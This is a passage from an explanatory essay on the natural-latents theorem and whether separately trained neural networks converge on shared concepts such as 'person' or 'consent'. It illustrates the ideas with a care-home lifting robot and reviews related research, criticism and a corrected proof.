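Fixing the default isn't always enough to tell whether someone was harmed, because what would have happened may leave no trace. In the example of the two drugs, half of the patients who died after treatment 2 would have survived untreated. With no treatment as the default, hospital files that record only treatments and outcomes leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the drug harmed a particular patient who died. A marker that showed in both blood and tissue whether she could have recovered on her own would remove that uncertainty.

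Evidence of "consent" may exist in only one place. *Condensation and Relevance* contrasts information found in one place, such as the birthdate on an identity document, with information spread throughout a thing, such as the quality of a work of art. Agreement to a lift is usually of the first kind. In the invented month of 200 button presses, residents had agreed to the lift in 190 cases. If the only evidence of who agreed is the resident's memory, knowing everything else about the world would still leave the full 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each press, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

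People have long deliberately kept redundant records of consent. Both parties to a contract keep a signed copy, and a witness may sign as well. The home could similarly record the resident's spoken answer, the button press and a carer's note.

Copying a record of consent, however, gives no further evidence that the person agreed. The advertising companies in IAB Europe's framework can all receive the same consent string, so anyone could recover its value from any of their up-to-date databases. The string's value is close to a perfect natural latent among those databases, whether or not the user understood the banner. Models trained on these databases would probably share a variable for "the string contains a yes", and none would need a variable for agreement.

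### Whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts

The theorem applies to models whose latent variables explain everything the two parts share. The paper reports no experiments on trained networks, so it doesn't show how closely they meet this condition. It is partly motivated by a broader conjecture in Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which proposes that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to parts far away, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same concepts.

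There is considerable evidence that the representations of different models converge to some extent. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn similar internal representations despite different starting points, sizes, architectures and tasks, and that similarities also appear between vision and language models. The similarity grows as the networks become larger and better. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that they are all approaching a single model of reality.

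*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is the most direct challenge. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. Trained models scored 0.612, but models with random parameters scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore came from the shared architecture, and training made the models less alike. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high score by itself is therefore weak evidence that two networks share a learned concept such as "person".

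*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked more directly at the word "person". It let categories emerge from the representations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT, and compared them with categories that people had labelled. The paper summarised the result as "ELMo knows people, BERT knows dates". It cautions that its method can miss structure that is present, so BERT may have had a category for people that the study didn't find. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

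Convergence can come from the training method as well as from the world. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about simplified networks that contain only linear steps. If two such networks are trained by the standard method of stochastic gradient descent, they end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation, even when their widths, depths and training data differ. Most of the equally good solutions lack this property, so the training method selects it. The proof also suggests at least six ways the match can break. Even if two networks matched perfectly up to a rotation, a classifier for "person" built on one would fail on the other until somebody found the rotation.

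Current systems also learn from much the same photographs, text and code, which people made for their own purposes. Two networks might therefore agree about people because both learned from human descriptions of them. That agreement could still be useful in a care home, but it would be weaker evidence about how a system trained mainly on lidar or load sensors would represent people. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies the question in a more abstract setting, using machines that change state as they turn a stream of inputs into outputs. It describes the extent of the Platonic hypothesis as unclear.

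### Criticism and follow-up work

Even if a translation exists, it may be hard to find. For example, Bob's variable could be an encrypted copy of all his data, which would determine the value of Alice's variable, but nobody would be able to work out that value from it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

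The theorem is also limited because it requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations they share, although it allows the new model to have extra sensors, which de Blanc's method did not. Engineers often replace a model because its predictions were wrong, and in those cases the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly.

Another objection is that the examples are circular. A commenter on an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, complained that starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards assumes the concept that the theory should explain. The commenter preferred the example of thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and developed its concepts later. The coin example has the same weakness, because its designer decided in advance that there were two kinds. The objection is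 stronger against the claim that the world contains a ready-made set of concepts than against the theorem, which can be used to test any variable, however it was chosen.

Besides the exact, "deterministic" condition described here, Wentworth and Lorell use a looser "stochastic" one, under which the latent variable may include random noise that the data don't determine. They announced a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, even approximately, a comparable deterministic one exists too. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. The forum version of *Natural Latents* now carries a correction. The theorem about translation still holds, but because of the flaw it may cover fewer cases than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped. They had a new proof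 by August 2026, according to the updated post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but outsiders have had little time to check it.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea from one variable to many. *A Summary of Condensation* explains that each latent variable belongs to a particular group of observations. It gives the example of 36 points in four clusters, which themselves form two groups. Each cluster and each group has a variable for its centre, and one more variable describes the shape that all the clusters share. Good models of such data attach each piece of information only to the points it affects. If two models do this perfectly, each variable in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and the broader variables above that counterpart. The theorem about natural latents follows as a special case.

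This structure suits a care home better than a single variable, since some facts concern one resident and others everyone in the building. But in a perfect condensation, any single observation in a group must reveal every variable the group shares, so consent is no easier to recover. *Research Directions in Condensation* calls for better developed examples to which theorems of this kind would apply.

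### Choosing which variable a word names

A body has many properties that leave evidence in several places, and "person" could refer to more than one of them. Cameras show a human shape, cells contain human DNA, and a pulse, breathing and warmth all indicate life. These properties usually occur together. But when the resident in the panel's example died in the night, her pulse stopped while her shape and DNA remained. Whether the robot was lifting a person then depended on which property "person" referred to, and no further measurement of her body could have settled that.

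A natural latent can also be the wrong definition of "person". Weight is easy to recover from the robot's arm, a bathroom scale or a medical file, so "warm body above 20 kilograms" would carry over well from one model to the next, and each new model would leave out the visiting child. The theorem concerns whether a variable translates between models, not whether it is a good definition.

Engineers can still narrow the options by measuring how much uncertainty each sensor leaves about each candidate and reporting which candidates a future model is likely to share. The law or the residents can then choose among them, for example by deciding that "person" means any living human body. If the model is later replaced, they don't have to choose again for ordinary cases, because the engineers only have to find the matching variable and check it against two independent sources. The home still has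 to decide whether a carer may press the button for a resident.
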